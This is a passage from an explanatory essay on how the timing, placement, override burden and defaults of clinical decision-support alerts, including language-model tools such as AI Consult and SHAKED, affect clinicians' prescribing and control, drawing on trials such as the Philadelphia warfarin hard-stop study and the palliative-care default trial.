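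A score with no recommendation attached leaves clinicians about as much control as any advice can, because there is nothing to comply with. The trial can't show why clinicians carried on as before. They may have already known which patients were close to death, had no further treatment to offer, or clicked past the number. 2 Minute Medicine suggests that asking clinicians about their experience of the alert would have helped.

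Other evidence suggests that predictions have more effect when they come with a task. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found mixed results for decision support but a clear difference between AI built into clinical work and AI that only delivered alerts. In one American study it covers, a machine-learning model triggered nudges for clinicians to talk with patients about serious illness, and the share with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. However, the review compares different tools for different conditions, so it can't isolate the effect of building AI into clinical work.

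### While ordering and at signing

Advice given during order entry can address the treatment the clinician is already choosing. PROMPT-AHF, another randomized trial in patients hospitalized with heart failure, tested an alert of this kind. According to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* (2023), the alert showed relevant facts about the patient, recommended heart-failure drugs for that patient, and linked to an order set. The score in REVEAL-HF came with neither drug recommendations nor a quick way to order them. The doctor can still disagree with the alert, but agreeing takes less work than looking for an alternative.

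Under HL7's guide, advice given when the doctor signs can be more specific to the patient. But by then the doctor has already decided, and may have told the patient what will happen next.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing problem in the design of AI Consult, a language-model tool used in Kenyan primary care clinics. Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, first considered having the tool check the clinician's plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Some also wrote their notes after the visit, so a patient could be collecting the drugs before any advice about them appeared.

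The same awkwardness could easily arise in a hospital. If our doctor tells the patient at the bedside to expect trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and signs the order an hour later, following a warning at signing means walking back to explain the change. The doctor still has the same formal right to change the order, but using it is now harder. Late advice therefore makes clinicians more likely to keep their original plan, whereas the usual worry is that decision support pushes them away from it.

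Speed matters for similar reasons. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that AI Consult's replies arrived too slowly to be useful, so they rebuilt the software until the average reply took under three seconds.

### On a separate screen

Advice in a separate application doesn't interrupt clinicians. They have to remember that the application exists, open it, and usually return to the patient's record to act on the advice.

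A 2025 interview study, *Opportunities and Challenges Associated with the Pilot Implementation of Clinical Decision Support*, shows how many small obstacles clinicians can face in using a tool they have to open themselves. The researchers interviewed six clinicians, three managers and three vendor staff after a rural hospital in New South Wales tried a commercial system and dropped it. Emergency doctors had used a phone app that showed patient information and test results. It ran on a dedicated device, which they forgot to charge. Logins failed, and some doctors didn't bother to restore them. The Wi-Fi had "black holes". The app's data could be out of date and it couldn't write to the record, so doctors who read a critical result in the app had to open it again there.

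One doctor recalled that the app had 10 to 15 users at first, and that about half "dropped off fairly rapidly". Many didn't return after the vendor fixed the early faults. Those who stayed had often helped to design the app, and they liked being able to move around the department with it. Even they used it less over time, as the improvements they hoped for weren't made.

Nurses in the same hospital stopped using a dashboard for monitoring COVID patients after two weeks. It sent alerts even when a patient had only taken off the monitoring device or walked out of Bluetooth range. Unlike the emergency doctors, the nurses had little say in the design. The study relies on what 12 people remembered, and many of the problems were ordinary technical failures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of separate screens themselves. But such failures can lead clinicians to abandon an optional tool,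 which they can't do with the main record.

Clinicians can also stop opening a tool that works. Researchers evaluated SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the evaluation, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025) appears to describe the same study. It gives the location as the Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, and classes the study as observational, so the researchers did not assign patients to the two units at random.

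Physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the decline, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with SHAKED and the unit without it. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077).

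Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83), which Yesil attributes to fatigue. If a physician had a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, the chance would be about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Fatigue could explain the decline in use within a shift, although a growing backlog of patients would produce the same pattern. Fatigue doesn't explain the decline over four weeks, because every shift starts again at the first hour. Something else probably changed in that time. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases the tool was good for. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which gives some support to the second explanation. Experienced physicians may also have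 got tired of opening a tool that gave appropriate answers but only told them what they already thought.

These explanations have different implications for control. A physician who skips SHAKED because the case is simple is choosing when to use it. One who skips it in the ninth hour of a shift because eleven people are waiting lacks the time to get advice they might want. The usage figures record only what physicians did, so they count both as non-use.

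A decline like this isn't inevitable. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the language model daily, and five stopped using it after trying it. For most of the month it could only search the hospital's own clinical documents, so physicians went to it with questions they already had. But the pilot included only a few senior doctors, who had enrolled and received training, and a month is too short to rule out a later decline.

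### Advice on request and advice in the background

One obvious remedy for falling use is to run the tool automatically. Penda made this change to AI Consult, replacing a version that clinicians had to ask for, so the two versions can be compared. The evidence comes from primary care in and around Nairobi, mostly from clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship, so it may not carry over to hospital doctors.

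In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button to receive feedback on the visit. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the clinics had this version. In 62% of cases, clinicians left their notes unchanged. Choosing when to ask for advice evidently did not make them good at judging it. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes.

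The second version, from January 2025, checks the notes in the background whenever the clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications. A green tick means there are no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. Only a red pop-up, used for serious problems, interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing (a soft stop).

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who either had or did not have this version. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visit notes without knowing which group they came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

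The pop-ups did not achieve this alone. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose warnings the software logged but did not display. The figure fell to 20% after Penda had made the tool more reliable, appointed colleagues to promote it, and begun telling clinicians their rate of unresolved warnings and how it ranked against their peers'. Korom and colleagues present the ranking as positive encouragement and say the tool preserves autonomy because clinicians make every final decision. But a clinician who knows that managers count unresolved warnings has a reason to comply that is unrelated to the patient, so some of the improvement may be due to managers' attention rather than the placement of the advice.

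The randomized trial that followed added no incentives of this kind. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), analysed data on 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better when clinicians had the tool.

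A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They therefore acted at least partly on about 77% of these alerts, whereas with the on-request version they had changed their notes in only 38% of cases. The comparison favours the newer version, because red alerts concern the most serious problems and the earlier figure covers advice of every kind. Running the tool automatically probably led clinicians to use more of its advice, but there is no good evidence yet that patients recovered better as a result.

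### Showing nothing when the model is unsure

Another way to reduce the burden of advice is to give less of it. In selective prediction, the system withholds predictions that are likely to mislead and notifies the clinician that it has done so. This could preserve clinicians' control by leaving them to decide for themselves where the AI is least reliable, but it works as intended only if they decide as they would have without AI.

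*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. They read written cases drawn from a set of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the model's predictions or only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

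The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the test more realistic, and these made up about 11% of the withheld predictions. A hospital would not know the diagnoses in advance, so it would be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold.

The table gives the results for the conditions where the model's prediction was one of those marked for withholding.

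| | No AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and miss more necessary treatment, as automation bias would. Withholding those predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed it, against 31% without AI, and their diagnoses showed the same pattern. That is a bad trade-off in this setting, because Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

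The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the later misses. But a general decline in effort would probably also have affected unnecessary treatment, which stayed at its original level. More likely, clinicians took the message as a hint. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may have read "defers" as "doesn't have it", even though everyone had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to those conditions and away from the one whose prediction was hidden.

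When the model withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatment rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. Experience with these systems may teach clinicians what a withheld prediction means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

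Leaving out the message wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because clinicians also interpret a blank screen. An early design of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no fault with the notes, and clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green tick so they would know they could carry on.

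## What it takes to override an alert

A clinician who disagrees with an alert still has to override it. Hospitals decide how hard that is, from a single click to a block that clinicians cannot override. Making overrides harder can make clinicians follow advice more often, but it also makes wrong advice equally hard to override.

### From one click to no way through

The easiest override is a single click. The doctor closes the warning about warfarin, and the order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole goes through. Even a doctor on a bad night can manage that, so a one-click alert takes away very little actual control. But closing it can become a habit, and the doctor may click before reading.

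Responding to an alert can also feel significant even when it takes only a click. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports how administrators and prescribers described the pop-ups introduced after the state's STOP Act limited opioid prescriptions. Some pop-ups gave information, some warned that a prescription exceeded the limit, and others had the prescriber tick yes or no to a question about compliance with the Act. Ticking a box takes no longer than closing a message, but the prescriber has then stated whether they are complying with the law, and may feel less free as a result.

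Choosing a reason from a list takes a few seconds more. This is meant to make clinicians reconsider while they look for the right entry, but they can also pick the first one. The list may not contain the real reason, such as an unrecorded reaction to nitrofurantoin. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, found no standard list. They sorted 150 different entries from six organisations, along with reasons from 30 articles, into six groups. In some groups the clinician disputes the advice, for instance because it doesn't apply to the patient or rests on weak evidence. In others the advice may be sound, but it comes at a bad moment, conflicts with the patient's wishes or isn't feasible.

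Typing a reason that colleagues can read takes extra time, but the main burden is social. A junior doctor who knows that a consultant will see the explanation may give up an order they can't defend, or one they could defend but would rather not argue about. Some clinicians will also wonder how the entry would look in court. A doctor with a good reason loses half a minute, but colleagues learn what the reason is, such as a plan to check the patient's INR.

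If overriding an alert requires a phone call, the doctor has to find the number, wait for an answer and persuade a pharmacist, who may know more about the drugs but less about the patient. Many doctors will feel that they are asking for permission. If the system allows no override, a doctor who disagrees can only choose another treatment or find a way around the system.

### Asking for a reason

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested two of these burdens in randomized trials that began a week apart in August 2006. Both trials recorded what clinicians ordered, but not how free they felt to decide.

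One intervention required clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, can cause bleeding in patients on warfarin. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about the combination. The control group got the vendor's standard message box, described in the trial as passive because it needed no response. The other group got a customized alert that, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, had them specify a "reason for override".

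Requiring a reason didn't help. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the 464 customized alerts and 28% of the 560 standard ones. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that clinicians will reconsider an order if they have to justify it to a computer. They may already have had reasons, or may have entered whatever would close the window.

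### The nearly hard stop

The other trial tested an alert that was much harder to override, for the same drug pair as in our example. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was one of "the very, very few" interactions shown to matter, so a block was more likely to be justified for this pair than for most.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals and analysed data on 1,971 of them, nearly all resident physicians. The alert concerned two drugs, one an antibiotic. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited except in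 cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor with an urgent need had to call the pharmacy.

The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because of one exemption. Clinicians could proceed without a phone call by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They used the exemption for only seven alerts, perhaps partly because the alert wording, as Strom and Schinnar reproduce it, mentions the phone call but not the exemption.

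The control group had the hospital's standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk after the order had gone through. Doctors in either group could end up talking to a pharmacist, but in the intervention group the doctor had to make the call, and the patient waited in the meantime.

After 111 of 194 nearly hard stops (57.2%), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, where the software silently logged when an alert would have fired, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the nearly hard stop.

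Both percentages are imperfect measures of how often clinicians dropped the dangerous combination. In 78 of the 83 cases where clinicians in the intervention group reordered, the drug was warfarin, according to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. According to the message, doctors who wanted warfarin had to discontinue the antibiotic before their order would go through. A doctor who did this within ten minutes could apparently count as a failure. In the control group, ten minutes was probably too short for a pharmacist to notice the order and call, so the 13.5% may exclude later changes in treatment. The block clearly changed what doctors did in the first few minutes, but its advantage over a pharmacist's call by the end of the day is less certain.

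The effect also faded. The share of desired responses declined steadily after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, a few weeks before its planned end, because the block had disrupted treatment for four patients. One received trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the preventive course they should have had. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But alerts had fired for only 52 patients in the intervention group, so the researchers linked the block to a treatment problem in about one in 13 of them.

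The same board initially had the opposite ethical concern. It was so sure the block would work that it worried about withholding it from the control group, and approved the study only with monthly monitoring. Without that monitoring, the researchers might have reported a fourfold improvement and nothing else.

Every doctor in the intervention group could formally get an urgent order through, but the four cases show that this isn't enough for actual control. Nobody reported asking the doctors involved why they didn't call. They may have taken "completely prohibited" literally, or meant to call later and forgotten.

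No one knows whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs and counting the bleeds. The hospitals kept the pharmacist's call instead of the block. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the difference in their results can't be entirely due to the effort of overriding an alert. But the difference was large. Requiring clinicians to give a reason barely changed prescribing, while requiring a phone call changed it sharply and delayed treatment that some patients needed.

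### When hard stops are acceptable

Powers and colleagues published a systematic review of hard stops in 2018. TechTarget reports that they saw an important role for these alerts, but wanted hospitals to check for harm and keep users involved in the design. In one of the studies they reviewed, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because they rarely encountered them. This explanation is plausible, since a doctor who has to phone the pharmacy twice a year will probably see the call as a sensible precaution, but having to phone twice a shift takes away a good deal of the doctor's control over the work.

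The evidence on how hard stops affect clinicians' wellbeing is poor. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites another review that named interruptive and hard-stop alerts among the causes of burnout, but rates the evidence that decision support increases burnout as very low.

A hard stop isn't justified just because it rarely fires, though. The Philadelphia block fired for only about a hundred drug orders a quarter among the half of clinicians subject to it, and it still delayed treatment. A hard stop is easiest to defend when almost no patient could need the blocked order, or when someone with authority to release the order always answers quickly.

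### Changing prescriptions without a block

The INSPIRE trials show that hospitals can change prescribing while leaving clinicians free to override alerts. The trials concerned extended-spectrum antibiotics, which work against more bacteria, including some resistant ones. Hospitals try to use these drugs sparingly so that resistance doesn't spread, but doctors often choose them in the first days of an infection, before laboratory tests have identified the bacteria. *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024* reports that about half of adults in hospital with pneumonia receive unnecessarily broad antibiotics.

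The *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2021) and a parallel trial on urinary infections randomized 59 American community hospitals. Two further trials, on abdominal and skin infections, covered 92 hospitals. One group of hospitals relied on routine efforts to improve prescribing, such as educational materials and coaching calls. In the other group, clinicians also saw a prompt when they ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic during the first three days. The prompt showed the patient's estimated risk of a resistant infection and, if the risk was low, recommended a standard antibiotic. The clinician could still order the original drug.

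*Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026) combined data from all four trials for 36,861 patients with cancer. Doctors have good reason to fear infections in these patients, which makes this a demanding test of the prompts. According to an abstract of the analysis, days of extended-spectrum treatment fell by 27% (95% confidence interval 20% to 34%), with no observed difference in safety. None of the patients were critically ill, so the result may not apply in intensive care. The prompts were also part of a bundle, and we can't tell from the trials how much each part contributed. Like the Philadelphia trials, they measured prescriptions, not perceived control.

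Asking for a reason did not work, but these prompts did, possibly because they gave clinicians useful new information. A doctor who orders a broad antibiotic is usually worried about resistant bacteria, and the prompt gave a figure for that patient's risk and a drug to use instead. The NSAID alert warned about a combination that many doctors probably already knew was risky. The heart-failure score in REVEAL-HF was also specific to the patient, but it came without a recommendation and changed little. This explanation is a guess, because the trials were very different, but it suggests that hospitals should improve the information in an alert before making the alert harder to override.

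Interruptive alerts that clinicians can override often have some effect. In a review of such alerts for hospital prescribing, summarised on AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, 17 of 23 studies found a statistically significant benefit. Many studies in this field count only errors or prescriptions, so the benefit was not always to patients' health.

### Why clinicians override most alerts

Poly and colleagues' 2020 review of 23 studies, cited by AHRQ, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. It also found that between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the type of alert. The override rate is the usual evidence that alerts fail and is often quoted as proof of carelessness or fatigue, but it doesn't measure whether the overrides were appropriate.

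Alerts for uncommon problems will mostly be false, even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of patients have the problem that an alert is meant to catch. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it fires for 80% of the patients with the problem. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of the patients without it. For 10,000 patients, the numbers are:

| | Have the problem | Don't have it | Total |
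|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is

160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%

A clinician with perfect judgment would override the other 86%. In the earlier formula, *d* is 0.86, *c* is 1 and *e* is 0. This clinician has full control and uses it well, but a manager who sees only the override rate might send them for retraining.

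A clinician who dismisses every alert unread has an override rate of 100%, only 14 points higher than the careful clinician's. But their patients are much worse off, because they act on none of the 160 real problems that the careful clinician addresses.

A hospital that wants clinicians to take alerts seriously gains most by reducing false alerts. In the same example, if the alert caught every patient with the problem, only 17% of alerts would be true (200 of 1,180). If specificity rose to 99% instead, there would be 98 false alerts, and 62% of alerts would be true (160 of 258).

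Real systems vary widely in how often their alerts are right. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies, in which the positive predictive value of alerts ranged from 8% to 83%. It was higher when the software used patient data such as laboratory results and other illnesses. AHRQ describes a study that ran two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored alerts to the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at both catching real problems and avoiding false alarms.

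An override can also be right when the alert is correct. In Poly's review, the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding include that the patient had tolerated the drug, the benefits outweighed the risks, there was no reasonable alternative, and the clinician planned to monitor the patient. Some clinicians who overrode an alert said they would adjust the dose as it recommended.

This doesn't rule out alert fatigue, which is declining attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones. In the example, a clinician sees about six false alerts for each true one. It is reasonable to learn to dismiss them quickly, but the clinician will sometimes miss a true one as a result. Researchers have no settled way to measure fatigue, however, and AHRQ rates the evidence linking it to decision support as very low, while noting that studies outside its review may be stronger. A high override rate alone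 can't establish fatigue. Better evidence would be that clinicians who have seen more alerts override more of the true ones. The fading effect of the Philadelphia block would fit that pattern, but clinicians might also have learned which patients needed both drugs.

### Overrides as information

If many overrides are correct, a hospital could learn from them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that overrides are the most valuable data a clinical AI system produces. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and orders something else makes a similar choice, but with expert knowledge and real consequences, and the patient's later health gives some indication of whether that choice was good.

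Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, and each cause calls for a different response. Sometimes the clinician has information that the system lacks, like our patient's reaction to nitrofurantoin, and the remedy is better data. Sometimes the clinician has the same information as the system but disagrees with the recommendation, which is a reason to reconsider it. A clinician may also agree but have no time to act, or have to follow a local protocol that requires something else. Or the clinician may not feel able to carry out the recommendation. Hospitals could use these categories to review ordinary alerts without training any AI.

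Singh and colleagues worry most about clinicians who override advice because they are unable to act on it. They imagine a sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug, which 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override because they have never started a patient on it. A system that simply learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug, a problem they call suppression bias. They propose estimating each clinician's capability and giving more weight to the choices of capable ones.

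The solution depends heavily on the weights. In a simplified version where responses count as votes, 15 capable clinicians accept the drug with one vote each, and the 35 others reject it. If the others get 0.3 of a vote each, acceptance wins by 15 to 10.5. If they get 0.8, rejection wins by 28 to 15. The paper does not fix the weights and leaves the form of the weighting for later comparison.

A deeper problem is how to determine which clinicians are capable. The system estimates capability partly from how well its own model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who is right when the model is wrong may look incompetent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes. That would require separating the effect of the override from other influences on the patient, which is difficult with routine records. They also point out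 that once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can override it or show that dropping it was a mistake.

The system would also have to infer the cause of each override from patterns of behaviour and any reasons clinicians give. The argument is weakest for the hospital alerts discussed here, because Singh and colleagues built their approach for long-term conditions, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months. They describe drug alerts as one-off events with little context or follow-up. They work for Altitude, a company that has used such a system on a single platform, and their paper reports no results from testing the method.

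The proposed system includes a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's capability falls short. Like Penda's ranking of clinicians, this could push clinicians to comply with alerts for reasons unrelated to the patient, which would make their overrides a poorer guide to what they think.

### Why hospitals keep poor alerts

Hospitals often know that their alerts are unpopular and keep them anyway. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 people from Australian hospitals commented on how well the alerts in their order-entry systems worked. Eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive. None offered evidence for their view, and one complained that alerts were "hard to take out after we put in".

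*Qualitative study of challenges with recruitment of hospitals* (Baysari, Van Dort and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty in setting up a controlled trial of drug-interaction alerts. No controlled trial had tested whether whole sets of these alerts reduce errors and harm. Hospitals were willing to take part in this one, but not to introduce an electronic record with the alerts off, so the researchers interviewed 20 senior staff at six hospitals about the obstacles.

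The most common worry was harm to patients. One interviewee recalled a death from a drug interaction and said that an alert would have prevented it, "if they read it". Others thought that doctors, especially those who come from hospitals where the alerts are on, assume the system will catch their mistakes and so don't check for themselves. Once clinicians rely on a warning, they take its absence to mean there is no problem. Removing an alert without telling anyone can therefore be risky even if the alert is of little use.

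They also feared for the hospital. One thought it would not "have a leg to stand on" if a patient sued after it had chosen not to switch on a safety feature it already owned. Another compared turning off alerts to disabling the safety features in a car. Some mentioned political pressure to show results from an expensive new system. These were the views of senior staff, some of whom had not taken part in their hospital's decision about the trial. The study did not test whether the legal fear was justified, but even an unjustified fear can keep an alert running.

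Their reasoning resembles that of the ethics board in Philadelphia, which also assumed that an alert was beneficial and saw the risk in going without it. Incentives also favor keeping alerts, because everyone can see the connection if a patient dies after a hospital removes one, but if forty false alerts cause a doctor to miss a true one, nobody is likely to blame the false alerts or the committee that approved them.

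Regulation has added to the pressure. From around 2014, hospitals had to keep drug-interaction and allergy checks enabled for the whole reporting period to qualify for US government payments for adopting electronic records. AHRQ notes that most decision support now comes from vendors and fits local needs less closely than the systems hospitals once built themselves.

Indiana University Health, which runs 16 hospitals, sharply reduced its alerts after they had built up over several years and begun to interfere with care, according to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*. Baysari's interviewees suggested lowering the risk by running alerts in the background, where pharmacists can see them but prescribers can't.

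A little evidence also suggests that removing alerts can be safe. AHRQ describes two studies of hospitals and clinics that removed or changed inappropriate allergy alerts for beta-lactams, the group of antibiotics that includes penicillin. Prescribing became safer, and severe allergic reactions did not increase. The studies weren't randomized, and AHRQ rates the evidence as very low, but they did measure patient outcomes after the alerts changed.

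## Default orders and preselected choices

A clinician has to do something to get past an alert, but with a default, only disagreement takes work.

### How a default works

Defaults influence doctors partly because changing them takes effort. If an order set for bladder infections opens with nitrofurantoin already ticked, choosing another antibiotic takes a few clicks and some thought. The doctor may also take the default as a recommendation, assuming that someone who knows about antibiotics ticked the box for a good reason. Or the doctor may sign the order without noticing that there was a choice.

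All three produce the same signed order, but they need different remedies. Making the box easier to untick doesn't help a doctor who never noticed it. A line explaining who chose nitrofurantoin, and why, would help a doctor who took the tick as advice.

Defaults also differ in how much they settle.

| Form | Example | If the clinician changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected dose or quantity | An opioid prescription opens with 10 tablets entered | The patient gets 10 tablets once the clinician signs |
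| Preticked item | An order set opens with nitrofurantoin ticked | The drug goes through with the rest of the set |
| Automatic order | The record orders a consultation unless someone cancels it | The consultation goes ahead without any action by the clinician |
| Active choice | The quantity field is blank | The order can't go through |

A preselected quantity fills in one detail of a prescription that the doctor has already decided to write, whereas an automatic order determines whether the patient gets the service. Active choice has no default, but someone still decides which options to list.

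### Consultations that happen unless someone cancels

The best hospital evidence on automatic orders comes from a trial of palliative care, which treats the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients decide what care they want. Clinicians often wait until a patient's last days or weeks to call palliative specialists, according to the trial's leader, Katherine Courtright (Healio, 2024). Courtright and colleagues ran the trial at 11 American hospitals from 2016 to 2018 and published the results in JAMA in 2024. Every hospital began with usual care, in which doctors had to request a consultation, and switched to automatic consultation orders at a randomly chosen time.

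Courtright explained the default to Smith and the other hosts of the GeriPal podcast. It covered patients aged 65 or over with chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure who met further criteria, such as repeated hospital stays. At 2 pm on the second day in hospital, the record created a consultation order. When the attending doctor opened the chart, an alert showed the reason for the order and instructions for cancelling it. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours and then went to the palliative care team. Scott Halpern, another of the researchers, said that cancelling took no more effort than ordering a consultation normally would.

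The main analysis covered 24,065 hospital stays of at least 72 hours. Patients had a palliative care consultation in 43.9% of stays under the default and 16.6% under usual care, and consultations happened about a day earlier under the default. Doctors cancelled 9.6% of the default orders. In 53.1% of cancellations, they said the patient had no palliative care needs at the time.

The default did not shorten hospital stays, the trial's main measure. The median stay was 0.5% shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. Under the default, the odds of going to hospice were 30% higher and those of leaving with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher, while deaths in hospital were similar.

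McKnight's reported a more hopeful figure, that consultations shortened stays by nearly 10%. According to Halpern, this secondary analysis estimated the effect on patients who had a consultation only because of the default. The simplest version of such an estimate divides the default's effect on everyone by the extra share of patients who got a consultation:

0.53% / (0.439 − 0.166) ≈ 1.9%

The researchers used a more elaborate model, and a ratio based on medians is only a rough check. But the gap suggests that the 10% figure depends heavily on the modelling, so the result for all patients is safer to rely on.

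The trial also can't separate the effect of the default from that of the alert that came with it. Doctors in the usual-care phase received neither, so the alert may have caused some of the extra consultations.

About 45% of patients under the default had no palliative care consultation even though their doctors hadn't cancelled the order. Some went home or died first. But the trial didn't require hospitals to hire more palliative staff, so the palliative teams had to choose whom to see. This shifted part of the decision from the attending doctor to the specialists. Attending doctors could cancel an order with little effort, but most of the new work went to other people. Courtright recalled that the palliative teams were "nervous" and "distressed" about the extra work before it began.

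*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach outside hospitals, in 562 outpatients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had identified. Palliative consultation was the default, and clinicians who opted out had to give a reason. Under this arrangement, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and fewer received systemic cancer treatment near the end of life (6% compared with 16%). The trial tested the default and the required reason together, but the default probably accounts for most of the effect, since asking for a reason did so little in the Philadelphia painkiller trial.

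### How many opioid tablets

Emergency departments have studied the default number of tablets in an opioid prescription. Larger first prescriptions are associated with continued use, so hospitals want to keep the number low.

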